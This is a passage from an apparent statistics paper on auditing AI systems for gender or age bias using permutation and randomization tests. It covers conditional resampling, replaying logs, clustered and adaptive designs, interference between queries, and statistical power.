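Suppose the program finds twelve years' experience on two CVs, one from a 35-year-old and one from a 60-year-old. The 60-year-old probably has more experience than the program found. The system reads the whole CV and gives the 60-year-old a higher score. $M_1$ can predict this from the applicant's age, which is where the gain comes from.

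Shuffled ages give no such gain, so the test rejects. If the system's noise has variance 0.25 and both models are linear regressions, the test rejects more than 90 percent of the time with 100 records at the 5 percent threshold. A larger log makes this worse, with the rejection rate approaching 100 percent.

Social scientists face the same problem when they try to show that one trait predicts an outcome even after controlling for another. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that false positive rates are highest, in some cases approaching 100 percent, when samples are large and the measurements are moderately reliable. In the example, half of the variance of $W$ comes from true experience and half from error.

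Shuffling ages only among CVs with the same recorded experience wouldn't help here. The test would still reject, because the older applicants in each group have more true experience. The methods in the next two subsections test whether $A$ and $Y$ are unrelated given what the auditor recorded. Unless that record captures everything related to $A$ that affects the system's output, they can't show whether the system uses $A$. Having the full text of the CVs doesn't guarantee this, because the auditor usually has to summarise each text for the models, and the summary may lose something that the system used.

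### Shuffling among similar queries

If $X$ is exact and takes only a few values, the auditor can shuffle labels among records with the same value. In the invented logs, this means shuffling gender separately among the 90 applicants with ten years' experience and the 110 without. Everyone in a group has the same score, so every shuffle leaves the men's average at 6.8 and the women's at 5.9. The p-value is 1, as it should be for a scorer that ignores gender.

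Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* that with many inputs, almost every record is unique, which leaves almost no matching records to shuffle the attribute between. The usual compromise is to group similar records into bins and shuffle within each bin, but this is only approximately valid. If one bin holds everyone with five to ten years' experience and the men in it tend to have closer to ten, their scores may be higher just because they have more experience.

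The approximation is good if the attribute's distribution changes slowly as $X$ changes, which statisticians call smoothness. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) expresses this assumption as a limit on how fast the distribution can change. For example, if the proportion of women changes by at most one percentage point per year of experience, it differs by at most two points across a two-year bin. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) shows that if the bins are too wide for how fast the distribution changes, the false positive rate can stay too high even in very large samples.

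Narrower bins make the test more accurate but leave fewer records to shuffle in each bin. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, studied bins that the analyst chooses after looking at $X$, but not at $A$ or $Y$. In the simplest version, the analyst sorts the records by $X$ and pairs neighbours. They proved that, under smoothness assumptions, bins of two reduce power by only a constant factor, so an auditor can keep the bins very small.

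Chen and colleagues also require that the test statistic stay the same if two records in a bin swap both their attributes and their outputs. The error difference doesn't normally meet this condition, because $M_0$ and $M_1$ use each record's own $X$. To meet it, the auditor could give the models the bin's average $X$ instead and keep each bin within one fold.

### Drawing the attribute again

Candès and colleagues took a different approach in *Panning for Gold* (2016), which introduced the conditional randomization test. The analyst draws new values of the attribute for every record, using probabilities that depend on the other inputs. For the invented logs, the procedure is:

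1. Compute the error difference from the real log.
2. Draw a new gender for every applicant. Those with ten years' experience become men with probability 60/90, and the others with probability 40/110. Leave the scores and the experience as they are.
3. Train the models again, compute the new error difference, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
4. Calculate the p-value by counting how many of the new error differences are at least as large as the real one, as in a randomization test.

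The new genders, $A^*$, are related to experience in the same way as the real ones, but they have no link of their own with the scores. The proof takes one line:

$$A^* \mid (X, Y) \;\overset{d}{=}\; A \mid X \;\overset{d}{=}\; A \mid (X, Y).$$

The first equality holds because the analyst drew $A^*$ using $X$ alone, and the second is the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the real genders are one more draw from the same distribution. An experiment works the same way, except that the experimenter knows the probabilities because they chose them.

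With a log, the auditor has to estimate the probabilities. Berrett and colleagues proved how much this can matter. If $Q_\star$ is the true distribution of all the attributes in the log given the other inputs, and $Q$ is the auditor's estimate, then under the null hypothesis

$$P(p \le \alpha \mid X, Y) \le \alpha + d_{TV}(Q_\star, Q).$$

$d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. Small errors in the estimated probabilities add up over a log. If the true probabilities are near one half and each estimate is wrong by one percentage point, the distance for 400 records is at most about 0.20. A test at the 5 percent threshold is then guaranteed only to have a false positive rate of 25 percent or less. For 10,000 records, this calculation gives no guarantee. These are worst-case bounds, and Berrett and colleagues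 expect simple statistics to have lower false positive rates.

They recommend estimating the probabilities from separate records that include the attribute and the other inputs. These records don't need to include the outputs, so an auditor might use CVs from before the vendor introduced the system. For a model with $k$ parameters and a log of $n$ entries, the number of separate records should be much larger than $n \times k$. With 400 log entries and 20 parameters, that means far more than 8,000 records.

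Berrett and colleagues tried this on records from a bicycle-hire scheme in Washington, D.C. They asked whether ride length was related to customer type after accounting for the route and time of day. They used 149,912 rides from September and November 2011 to estimate how ride lengths vary, then tested 7,346 rides from October. Ride lengths differed between members and casual customers (p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with their 1,000 draws). The day of the week made no clear difference (p about 0.2).

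Their own method, the conditional permutation test, shuffles the real attribute values instead of drawing new ones, but makes some shuffles more likely than others. Suppose a log has two applicants, one man and one woman, and only one of them has ten years' experience. An ordinary shuffle makes the experienced applicant the man half the time. With the probabilities from the invented logs, the conditional version does so with probability

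$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{7}{11}}{\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{7}{11} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{4}{11}} = \frac{7}{9}.$$

This method tolerates some errors that the conditional randomization test does not. For example, if the auditor's estimate of the odds of being a woman is twice the true value for every applicant, the error cancels out. In simulations where Berrett and colleagues deliberately used a wrong model, this method's false positive rate was often far lower than that of the conditional randomization test.

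That advantage doesn't always hold. Zhang, Chen and Leng (2026), in *CRT*, simulated an analyst who learns the attribute's distribution from a population that differs from the one being tested. At a nominal level of 5 percent, two versions of the conditional randomization test had false positive rates of 12.4 and 6.7 percent, and two versions of the conditional permutation test had rates of 22.9 and 7.4 percent. An auditor would run the same risk by learning how gender relates to experience from public CVs and applying that to one vendor's applicants. The method Zhang and colleagues propose adapts the estimates to the population under test, and its rate was 4.4 percent. However, their theory assumes that the attribute is a linear function of the other inputs plus noise, which can't be exactly true of a yes-or-no attribute.

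*Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) uses diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators, to draw the new attribute values. It uses half of the target data to learn the distribution and the other half for the test. The excess false positive rate still depends on how accurately the model has learned the distribution.

Of these methods, the holdout randomization test of Tansey and colleagues is the most similar to the error difference. The auditor trains one model on part of the data and measures its prediction error on the rest, then re-draws the attribute in that second part and measures the error again without retraining the model. The test is valid if the auditor knows the attribute's distribution, because the model never used the labels that the auditor re-draws.

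They also describe a cross-validated version that uses all the data, but they do not prove that it is valid. It trains one model per fold on the real labels and reuses those models for every re-drawn list. The same shortcut made the p-value for the eight CVs too small. This version worked well in their simulations, but retraining on every list would avoid the doubt about its validity.

The auditor can also re-draw the attribute conditional on the right answer, such as whether the applicant would have done the job well, rather than on the rest of the CV. Romano, Bates and Candès (2020) do this in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* to test the null hypothesis of equalized odds. They train a model to predict the system's output from the attribute and the right answer, and check whether its error on new data is lower with the real attributes than with re-drawn ones.

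Their test needs the right answers, but estimating the attribute's distribution given that single quantity is much easier than estimating it given a whole CV. In a simulation where 90 percent of people belonged to one group, an ordinary linear model had a typical error of 1.79 for that group and 4.96 for the minority, and the test gave p = 0.001. After they retrained the model with a penalty for violating equalized odds, the p-value was 0.452.

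### Why every repair needs an assumption

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that when $X$ is continuous, a test for logs that makes no assumption about smoothness or the attribute's distribution cannot be useful. If the test's false positive rate is at most 5 percent whenever $Y \perp A \mid X$ is true, then its power is at most 5 percent whenever $Y \perp A \mid X$ is false, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5 percent of the time.

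This is because a continuous variable can encode information in any of its decimal places. Suppose a system does use gender, and the log records $X$ to many decimal places. Now suppose a second log looks the same, except that the twentieth decimal of $X$ is odd for women and even for men. In the second log, applicants with the same $X$ all have the same gender, so the null hypothesis is true. An auditor who checked the twentieth decimal could still miss a code in the thirtieth. A test that usually rejects the null hypothesis on the first log will therefore also usually reject it on some log like the second, where it is true.

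The result still applies if the attribute and the output are discrete, as gender and a yes-or-no decision are. It doesn't apply if $X$ takes only a few values, because the auditor can then test each value separately. A CV is made of words rather than continuous numbers, but the auditor still can't test each value separately when no two CVs are the same.

Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee. In each situation where the null hypothesis is true, their false positive rate eventually falls to 5 percent as the sample grows, but this may take longer in some situations than in others. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that even a test of this kind can't detect every dependence. However large the sample, its power stays barely above 5 percent for some dependences. Two earlier papers had proposed tests that would have contradicted this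 result, but both proofs contained errors. Sutherland also constructed a test whose power approaches 100 percent for every dependence above a chosen strength.

An auditor who works from a log therefore has to state an assumption and defend it. They might assume that similar applicants have similar chances of being women, or that they have estimated those chances well. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) uses another assumption, that one variable tends to rise with another, as age does with experience. The log alone can't fully confirm such an assumption, so the auditor needs some knowledge of the applicants.

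Hidden decimals are unlikely to cause false positives in practice. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, studied a popular test and traced its false positives largely to errors in estimating how the variables depend on $X$. The test needs a suitable measure of similarity between values of $X$ to have good power, but they found that choosing one tends to produce more false positives. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of a test that becomes significant only after careful tuning.

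### Replaying the log

All of these methods re-draw the attribute in the auditor's dataset and leave the system's outputs as they were. Changing the attribute in the system's input is a different operation, and NeurIPS's meta-review of *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (2020) recommended that Romano and colleagues contrast the two. If the system is still running, the auditor can make that change and turn the log into an experiment:

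1. Take a random sample of logged queries and remove the recorded attribute from each.
2. Compute $X$ from what remains.
3. Assign new attribute values by a known random rule, and insert them.
4. Send the queries to the system in random order and record the new outputs.
5. Run the test on the new outputs, re-drawing the attributes by the rule from step 3.

No published audit appears to have combined replay with the error difference, but there is a short argument that the combination is valid. The auditor assigned the attribute, so the first step of the proof of Theorem 1 holds again. The auditor doesn't have to estimate probabilities or assume smoothness, and the impossibility result doesn't apply because the auditor knows the attribute's distribution. The test has to exclude the old outputs because they came from queries with the recorded attributes.

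Replay also solves the problem of the rough experience figure. Suppose the auditor adds a random date of birth to each CV in the age example. The new ages have no correlation with true experience, so they can't help $M_1$ correct errors in $W$. The squared error from not knowing $X$ is 0.50 with both the assigned ages and re-drawn ones. The test will reject at most 5 percent of the time, however badly the program extracts job dates.

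The queries are also more realistic than CVs that an auditor invents, because real applicants sent them. But replay can miss several kinds of dependence.

The most important thing replay misses is dependence through proxies, the other parts of the input that carry information about the attribute, such as a women's college or a career break. Replaying CVs with random names doesn't change these, so it won't show whether the system marks CVs down for them. In the age example, the scores in the original log have a correlation of about 0.54 with age if the system's noise has variance 0.25. Replay would correctly find that the date of birth has no effect, but a regulator might still care that older applicants score higher.

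The auditor can include some proxies in the experiment by changing the name, the pronouns and the college together. A rejection of the null hypothesis shows that the bundle as a whole matters, and the auditor can compare it with a replay that changes only the name. This works only for proxies that the auditor has noticed. It is also unclear whether some proxies should be changed, since a career break, for example, is partly a fact about the applicant's experience.

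Other attributes aren't in the text of the query. A chatbot may have stored a user's gender from earlier conversations, or a company may look up a customer's age from an account number. If the auditor replays those queries from a new account, the system won't have that information, and the test may miss an effect that real users would experience. The auditor would have to assign the attribute to whole accounts and build a history for each.

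Conversations are harder to replay than single queries. Suppose a user asked a chatbot for career advice, then wrote "Tell me more about the nursing course". If the replayed chatbot never mentions a nursing course, the second message no longer makes sense. The auditor can either replay just the first message, which misses any effect that appears later, or have another model play the user, which means the queries are no longer real.

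Finally, replay tests the system in use on the day of the replay. If the vendor has updated the model since it scored the applicants in the log, the new outputs may be weak evidence of how the old model treated them. A regulator investigating past decisions would need the vendor to have kept a copy of the old system, including any instructions, filters and databases it used. Without that copy, the regulator would have to rely on the log and the assumptions needed to analyse it.

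## When do dependent model outputs break the test?

Whether auditors invent CVs or replay a log, they usually send hundreds of queries to one system, and the outputs are rarely independent. CVs built from the same template get similar scores, a model update shifts all later scores, and a chatbot's answers may depend on what the auditor asked in earlier sessions.

Dependence between model outputs does not invalidate a test of the sharp null if the auditor assigned the attribute at random and re-draws it by the same design, because the proof of Theorem 1 relies only on the random draw that produced the labels. Tschantz and colleagues chose permutation tests for their experiments on Google partly because they could not justify assuming that different browsers received independent ads.

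The test breaks when the re-drawn labels don't follow the design. Suppose an auditor draws names for the CVs, checks whether the women's and men's CVs have similar average experience, and draws again if they don't. Every re-drawn list then has to pass the same check, or the comparison will include lists the auditor would have thrown away. The lists that pass don't have to form a mathematical group. In the earlier example with three orderings of four numbers, the p-value was invalid because nobody had picked the real ordering at random from those three. If an experimenter had picked one of three treatment lists at random, comparing it with the other two would be valid, as *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* explains.

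### Labels set per template

A common mismatch arises when the auditor sets the attribute once for several outputs but shuffles the labels as though each output had received its own. Suppose an auditor writes 40 prompt templates, picks 20 at random to describe a woman, has the rest describe a man, and collects ten scores from each. Scores from the same template have a correlation of 0.3 because some templates describe stronger applicants than others. The auditor then shuffles the 400 labels freely across templates.

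MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the factor by which this understates the variance. For clusters of $M$ observations with correlation $\rho$, it is

$$1 + (M-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7.$$

The difference between the women's and men's averages therefore has 3.7 times the variance that the shuffle implies, and its standard deviation is 1.92 times as large. A two-sided test at the 5 percent threshold rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96 of the shuffle's standard deviations, which equals 1.02 true standard deviations. If the attribute has no effect, the test rejects about 31 percent of the time.

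Collecting more outputs per template makes this worse. With 100 scores per template, the factor is 30.7 and the test rejects a true null about 72 percent of the time. At that sample size, even a correlation of 0.03, which an auditor might easily dismiss, would give a factor of 3.97 and a false positive rate of about a third.

Tschantz and colleagues saw this happen with real data. They ran ten browsers at a time, made five of them visit websites about cars, and collected up to 50 advertisements from each. They did this 20 times and compared several statistical tests. They then repeated the experiment without sending any browser to the car websites, so there was no effect to find. A chi-squared test, which treated every advertisement as an independent observation, was still significant in 12 of the 20 runs. Three permutation tests that moved whole browsers between groups were each significant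 once, about what one would expect from 20 tests at the 5 percent level.

The same repair works for the templates if all ten scores from a template move together. Each re-drawn list then gives 20 whole templates to the women and 20 to the men, as the real draw did.

Shuffling labels between whole templates works with any number of templates, but having few of them limits how small the p-value can be. Three templates against three give only 20 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value in a one-sided test is 0.05. The error difference normally stays the same if all the labels are switched, so at least two labellings share its highest value and the smallest p-value is 0.10. More calls per template would measure each template's average more precisely but would not add labellings. Four templates against four give 70 labellings, which lowers the two-sided minimum to 2/70, or 0.029.

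An auditor with few units can still gain a lot from a better statistic. In the Melbourne hospital trial that Zhang and Zhao reanalysed, six wards could lose their weekend services in 720 different orders. Re-drawing the order gave a p-value of 0.083 for the raw difference in length of stay, and 0.0042 for a statistic that adjusted for differences between the wards. The adjusted test is just as valid, provided that the analyst chooses the statistic before seeing the p-values.

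For the error difference, the auditor should also keep each template within one fold. If scores from one template are in both the training data and the held-out fold, $M_0$ may use the template's other details to predict its held-out scores from its training scores. The attribute is the same throughout the template, so it can then add little, and the test will miss real effects. But the test won't reject too often, because every re-drawn list is affected in the same way. Guo and colleagues make this point about their test for spillover, which doesn't need a special form of cross-validation for connected units.

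Correlation can also make a mismatched test too cautious, as free shuffling did with the paired CVs. Suppose the auditor instead gives a woman's name to five of the ten calls for each template and a man's name to the other five. Differences between templates cancel out of the comparison, so the real variance is 0.7 times the variance under free shuffling. A nominal 5 percent test would reject a true null about 2 percent of the time, and it would miss effects that shuffling within templates could detect.

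An audit should therefore report how many units received their own label. MacKinnon and colleagues consider it more important to report the number of clusters than the number of observations, and they also ask for the median and maximum cluster size. They cite Young's reanalysis of 53 published randomised experiments, in which many significant results lost significance under randomisation tests, particularly where a few clusters or observations strongly influenced the estimate. In medical audits, the natural unit can be the patient case. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, four models assessed the same six patients many times under different identities, and the analysis resampled whole cases to estimate uncertainty.

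### Is it the names or the gender?

When an auditor assigns names to CVs at random, the test can show that the names affect the system's output. Concluding that gender affects it takes a further assumption, because the auditor did not randomly assign genders to the names.

Suppose the auditor uses five women's names and five men's names, each on 40 of 400 CVs. The system ignores gender but adds one point to every CV with the name Emma, perhaps because its training data included many successful Emmas. CVs with women's names then score 0.2 points higher on average. If scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 1, a test comparing women's and men's averages rejects about half the time with 400 CVs and about 98 percent of the time with 1,600. The rejection is correct, since the names do affect the scores, but four of the five women's names get no advantage.

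To test whether scores depend on gender, the auditor can treat each name as a unit, averaging its scores and then shuffling the genders among the ten averages. There are 252 ways to label five names as women's and five as men's. If Emma's average is one point above nine equal averages, every labelling gives a gap of 0.2 points in one direction or the other, so the two-sided p-value is 1. If all five women's names have higher averages than all five men's names, the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008.

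This test needs several names per group. The name-based part of *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* used two names per group in its first study, which is enough to notice when one name gives unusual results. But shuffling names between two such groups would allow only six labellings, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value would be 0.17. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses 30 names, five for each combination of race and gender, and repeats its analysis leaving out each name in turn. In the example above, leaving out Emma would make the gap disappear. The benchmark also reuses surnames for men and women of the same race, so that only the first name changes with gender where possible.

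Using more names or leaving names out can't fix a difference that all the names in a group share, such as greater popularity. Zhang and Zhao call a test that shuffles genders among names a quasi-randomization test, because it assumes exchangeability instead of relying on a random draw. That assumption may be called into question later if someone notices a difference that the auditor overlooked.

Researchers have good reason to doubt that names are exchangeable. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that "a name rarely points to one clean attribute." *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* reports preferences for popular and older-sounding names. Names also suggest social class, which Vohra and Ravikiran concede their design can't separate from race.

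One remedy is to vary the other signal too. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) studies experiments that randomise several signals at once, with an application to whether race affects access to lawyers among clients with low and high incomes. If every message states the client's income, the reader has less need to guess it from the name. A résumé audit could do the same with schools or neighbourhoods, but this helps only with signals the auditor thought of.

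The evidence from human employers is more reassuring. Kline, Rose and Walters used 76 first names in their field experiment. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) reports that they could not reject the hypothesis that employers contacted all names of the same race and sex equally often (the smallest p-value was 0.24). Race and sex explained nearly all the variation between names, so a few odd names are unlikely to have produced the gap. The researchers acknowledge that the real cause could still be some other feature of names that is strongly correlated with race and sex. The results also come from American employers, and a language model may react to names differently.

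### Updates, memory and batches

A system can change during an audit, and the change may be much larger than the effect the auditor is looking for. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* gave the same cases to 24 configurations of 17 models. The reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the configuration, but none of 1,386 comparisons between patient identities remained significant after correction. The configurations also differed in their providers, serving software and prompt formats, so the models alone don't explain the range. But a vendor can change any of these without telling its customers, and the paper points out that most earlier audits used unversioned endpoints, where the auditor can't tell which version produced a response.

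An update to the system during the audit doesn't invalidate the test if the auditor sends the calls in random order, as in the earlier protocol. The sharp null then covers both versions of the system, so rejecting it means that the attribute affected at least one output from the old or new version.

If the auditor sends all the women's names on Monday and all the men's names on Tuesday, the problem can't be fixed afterwards. Even if the auditor tossed a coin to decide which group went first, the units are the two days, so there are only two possible labellings and the p-value can't be lower than 0.5. If the groups have to be sent one at a time, the auditor could use ten separate hours and pick five of them at random for women's names. That gives 252 possible labellings, and the test has to reassign the labels by whole hours.

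Including both groups in every hour and using a blocked permutation, which shuffles labels only among calls from the same hour, is usually better. AdFisher did this with its groups of ten browsers. Suppose exactly half of the calls in each hour have women's names, and an update halfway through the audit raises every later score by two points. Apart from that shift, scores have a standard deviation of 1. A free shuffle across hours would include lists with most of the women's names after the update, which the design could never have produced. It would imply twice the real variance, so a nominal 5 percent test would reject a true null only about 0.6 percent of the time.

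An auditor who assigned the labels without blocks can still add blocks later. If every choice of 200 calls out of 400 was equally likely, then the choices with the same number of women's names in each hour as the real list are also equally likely, so shuffling within hours is valid. The auditor can also use the outputs to find when an update happened and put a block boundary there, as long as they don't look at the labels. Under the sharp null, the outputs contain no information about the labels, so a boundary chosen from the outputs can't favour the real list over the shuffled ones.

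Smaller changes occur between runs of the same model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs of models configured to be deterministic. It also cites Bellibatlu and colleagues, who repeated identical prompts to clinical agents built on six models. Between 2.5 and 23.7 percent of repeated pairs led to different actions, depending on the model. For one agent, the figure was 2.2 percent for decisions about intensive care and 17.9 percent for caution with controlled substances.

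Variation like this adds only noise if it is independent from call to call. It may not be, since providers usually process several queries together in a batch, and rounding differences between batches can change an answer. Calls that arrive together may also go to the same machine or the same version of a model. If the auditor's script sends 20 women's names in one burst and 20 men's names in the next, each burst is a cluster, just as a template is. The script should mix the labels within every burst so that the auditor can shuffle them within bursts.

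Memory also creates clusters of dependent replies, so the audit unit may have to be a whole conversation or account. All replies from a unit share one label, so they must also share one label in each permutation. The simplest way to keep the units separate is to open a new account for each one.

A fresh account also has no history, so the auditor may miss effects that take time to develop. Tschantz and colleagues had one browser repeatedly visit the 100 most popular websites among women and another the 100 most popular among men. Before each visit, they checked whether Google had inferred a gender. Google inferred a gender for both browsers only during the fifth pass through the lists, more than 30 hours after the start. An audit that opened new browsers every hour would have missed any effect that depended on this inference. The auditor can solve this by building a history for each account,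 but the number of possible labellings then depends on the number of accounts, not the number of messages.

An auditor with few accounts could get more labellings by shuffling something else as well. For studies that compare how two groups change after a new policy, Halkiewicz and Kałuża (2025), in *Finite-Sample Inference for the Difference-in-Differences Estimator via Dual-Margin Permutation*, shuffle both the group labels and the labels that say whether an observation came before or after the policy. This greatly increases the number of labellings, and the test kept close to its intended false positive rate in their simulations. But they acknowledge that nobody randomises calendar time in such studies, so the test has to assume that observations from the two periods are exchangeable. If an auditor is testing whether a vendor's bias fix worked, an unrelated update in the same month could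 make that assumption false. Halkiewicz and Kałuża also cite earlier work by Bertrand and colleagues, in which tests that ignored correlation over time rejected true nulls at several times the intended rate.

### When earlier outputs decide later queries

In an adaptive audit, the auditor uses early outputs to decide what to send next. This can reduce the number of model calls, but the labels are no longer assigned by a simple shuffle.

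Suppose an auditor's program chooses each name after seeing the previous score. It picks a man's or woman's name for the first CV by a coin toss. After a score of 8 it sends a woman's name next with probability 0.9, and after a score of 5 it sends a man's name with probability 0.9. The system ignores names, but an update halfway through makes it stricter, so it gives 8 to the first five CVs and 5 to the next five. The program therefore tends to send women's names while scores are high and men's names once they are low. The two most likely lists of names each have a probability of 0.19. Both have women's names on the second to sixth CVs and men's names on the last four, and they differ only in the first name.

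For the list that starts with a woman's name, shuffling the ten labels freely gives a one-sided p-value of 5/210, or 0.024. Across all the lists the program could have produced, the free shuffle gives a p-value below 0.05 about 26 percent of the time, even though the names have no effect.

To repair this, the auditor runs the program again with the real outputs:

1. Keep the ten scores in their original order.
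2. Draw a new first label by a coin toss.
3. Give the program the new label and the real first score, and let it draw the second label. Continue to the last call.
4. Compute the statistic, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

If the names have no effect, the system would have returned the same scores whatever names it received, so each new list is one the program could have produced. For the list with women's names on the first six CVs, the p-value is now about 0.26. Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, trace this method to work from the 1970s.

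The auditor must know the assignment probabilities to use this method, so it doesn't work when a person decides by intuition what to send next. It also can't detect anything if the program makes no random choices, because the same outputs would then produce the same labels every time. Nair and Janson developed a more general method for such cases. The analyst draws new data in some convenient way, then weights each draw according to how likely the assignment rule was to produce it. Their method can detect effects even when the rule is deterministic, but it then assumes that each output depends only on the current query, which an auditor couldn't assume for a chatbot that remembers earlier ones. A version of their method tests whether the outputs changed over time, which could reveal an unannounced update during an adaptive audit.

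The auditor may also use early results to choose which CVs to test, rather than which names. Suppose the auditor tests CVs for nurses and for finance managers, sees which job has the larger gap in favour of women, and collects the same number of new CVs for that job. The auditor then analyses the old and new CVs for that job together. Chance gaps in the first stage influenced the choice of job, so even if the names have no effect, a one-sided test at the 5 percent threshold rejects about 9 percent of the time.

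*Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2024) handles this by conditioning on the choice. The auditor re-draws the names, checks which job they would have chosen after each re-drawn first stage, and keeps only the lists of names that lead to the same job as the real list. Testing only the CVs from the second stage is simpler, but it discards the first-stage data.

### When one query affects another

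Interference occurs when the attribute of one unit affects the output of another. This is a different problem from correlation between outputs that share a template, a time or an account. Tschantz and colleagues ran an experiment to see whether separate browsers were free of related cross-unit effects.

In each round, a new browser visited websites about cars and then collected advertisements from a news site. In half of the rounds, chosen at random, seven other browsers ran at the same time. Three of them also visited the car websites and four waited, and then all eight collected advertisements together. The browsers shared no cookies or cache. The researchers ran the experiment four times and counted how many different advertisements the main browser received:

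| Rounds | Different ads when alone | Different ads with seven others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 25 |
| 10 | 46 | 33 |
| 20 | 58 | 47 |
| 20 | 57 | 52 |

The main browser received less varied ads every time other browsers ran alongside it. The experiment doesn't show why, but Google may have linked browsers that ran on the same server, or advertisers may have had limited budgets. The result makes it hard to assume that separate accounts on an AI system are isolated from each other, especially if they share an internet address or a payment card.

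Interference doesn't raise the false positive rate, because the sharp null says that no label affects any output, including the outputs of other units. But with interference, a rejection can reflect the effect of other units' labels. Suppose an auditor sends two CVs from each account, one with a woman's name and one with a man's name, in random order. The system ignores the name on the CV it is scoring, but it keeps the account's previous CV in memory and takes off a point if that one had a woman's name. The CV with a man's name loses a point when it comes second, which is half the time, and the CV with a woman's name never does. Men's names therefore average half a point less than women's.

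With enough accounts, the test will correctly reject the null hypothesis, because names do affect scores. But an auditor who reports that the system marks men's CVs down has misunderstood the system. The order of the calls would help reveal the mistake, because the gap exists only among the second CVs. Sending each CV from a fresh account would remove the gap.

Guo and colleagues designed a separate test for spillover, their term for this kind of effect. They write the outcome of unit $i$ under a list of treatments $z$ as

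$$Y_i(z) = \mu + b(X_i) + z_i\,h(X_i) + g(X, z_{-i}) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $b$ is the baseline, $h$ is the effect of the unit's own treatment, $g$ is the effect of the other units' treatments $z_{-i}$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Procedure 1 tests whether $h$ and $g$ are both zero. The spillover test allows $h$ to be anything and checks only whether $g$ is zero.

Procedure 1 can't answer this question because it re-draws every unit's treatment. If a unit's own treatment matters, its outcome would have been different under most of the re-drawn lists, and the analyst doesn't know what it would have been. The spillover test avoids this by changing only other units' treatments:

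1. Write down which units might affect each other. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if unit $j$ might affect unit $i$, and 0 otherwise.
2. Pick some units at random, for example half of them. These are the focal units, and the test uses only their outcomes.
3. Train $M_0$ to predict the focal outcomes from each unit's own treatment and characteristics. Train $M_1$ with one more input, the number of treated neighbours, $\sum_j W_{ij} Z_j$. The statistic is again the difference in cross-validation error.
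4. Re-draw the treatments from the design, but keep those of the focal units as they were. Recompute the statistic many times and calculate the p-value as before.

If there is no spillover, the focal outcomes would have been the same under all of these lists, so the real statistic is equally likely to have any rank. If the analyst's list of connections is wrong, the test is still valid, but spillover is harder to detect.

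Guo and colleagues simulated 300 units in 20 clusters, such as households, with connections only inside each cluster. They chose ten clusters at random and treated one unit in each. The focal units were a random half of the untreated units in each cluster. They compared random forests with linear models and with the difference in averages between focal units with and without a treated neighbour.

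When the spillover was the same for every unit, all three methods detected it about equally well, and all three kept to the 5 percent level when there was no spillover. In a second version, the spillover depended on two characteristics of each unit. At its strongest it was +3 or +1 for some units, zero for others and −2 for the rest, compared with a direct effect of 1.5. The random forests detected this varying spillover far more often than the other two methods, because positive and negative effects partly cancel in an average. The rejection rates come from 100 simulated datasets per setting, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

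An auditor could use the same test to find out whether a name used in one conversation affects a chatbot's output in the next. They would hold two conversations in each account, with the second as the focal unit, and toss a separate coin to choose the name in each. $M_0$ would predict the second conversation's output from that conversation's name and content, and $M_1$ would also use the name from the first. The auditor would re-draw only the names from the first conversations. This would not work with the design that puts one woman's name and one man's name in every account, because fixing the second name would also fix the first, leaving nothing to re-draw.

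The spillover test works best when connections stay within small groups. Some systems learn continuously from all their users, such as a recommendation system that updates after every click. Each query can then affect every later one, and fresh accounts don't prevent this because the learning happens in the shared system. A randomization test can still show that the assigned attributes affected some output, but it can't show how the system would have developed if all its users had been women, because we observe only one history of the system.

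For that question, the unit is the whole system, so the auditor has a sample of one, which Tschantz and colleagues avoided by using browsers as the units. Even if the auditor could randomly choose which kind of user the system would learn from, there would be only two possible assignments, so the p-value could never be lower than 0.5. A company could start eight identical copies and let four learn from women's queries and four from men's, which gives 70 possible assignments. An outside auditor can rarely do this. They could randomly choose which weeks to send women's queries and which to send men's, but other users would still be influencing the system, and whatever it learned in one week could carry over into the next.

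## How many queries does the test need, and when is a simpler test better?

Theorem 1 limits only the false positive rate. An auditor who pays for every query also needs power, the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the behaviour does depend on the attribute.

### What determines the power

Guo and colleagues address power in their Theorem 2. It depends on the gain, $\Delta$, which measures how much better $M_1$ can predict with the real attribute values than with re-drawn ones:

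$$\Delta = \min_f E\big[(Y - f(X, A^*))^2\big] - \min_f E\big[(Y - f(X, A))^2\big].$$

Here $A$ is the real attribute, $A^*$ is a re-drawn one, and $f$ can be any function that $M_1$ is able to learn. With $n$ units and $k$ folds, the probability of missing the effect is at most of the order of

$$k \exp\left(-\frac{C\,n\,\Delta^2}{k\,M^4}\right),$$

where $M$ is a limit on the size of the outputs and $C$ is a small constant. The bound shrinks exponentially in $n\Delta^2$, so doubling the gain helps as much as quadrupling the number of queries.

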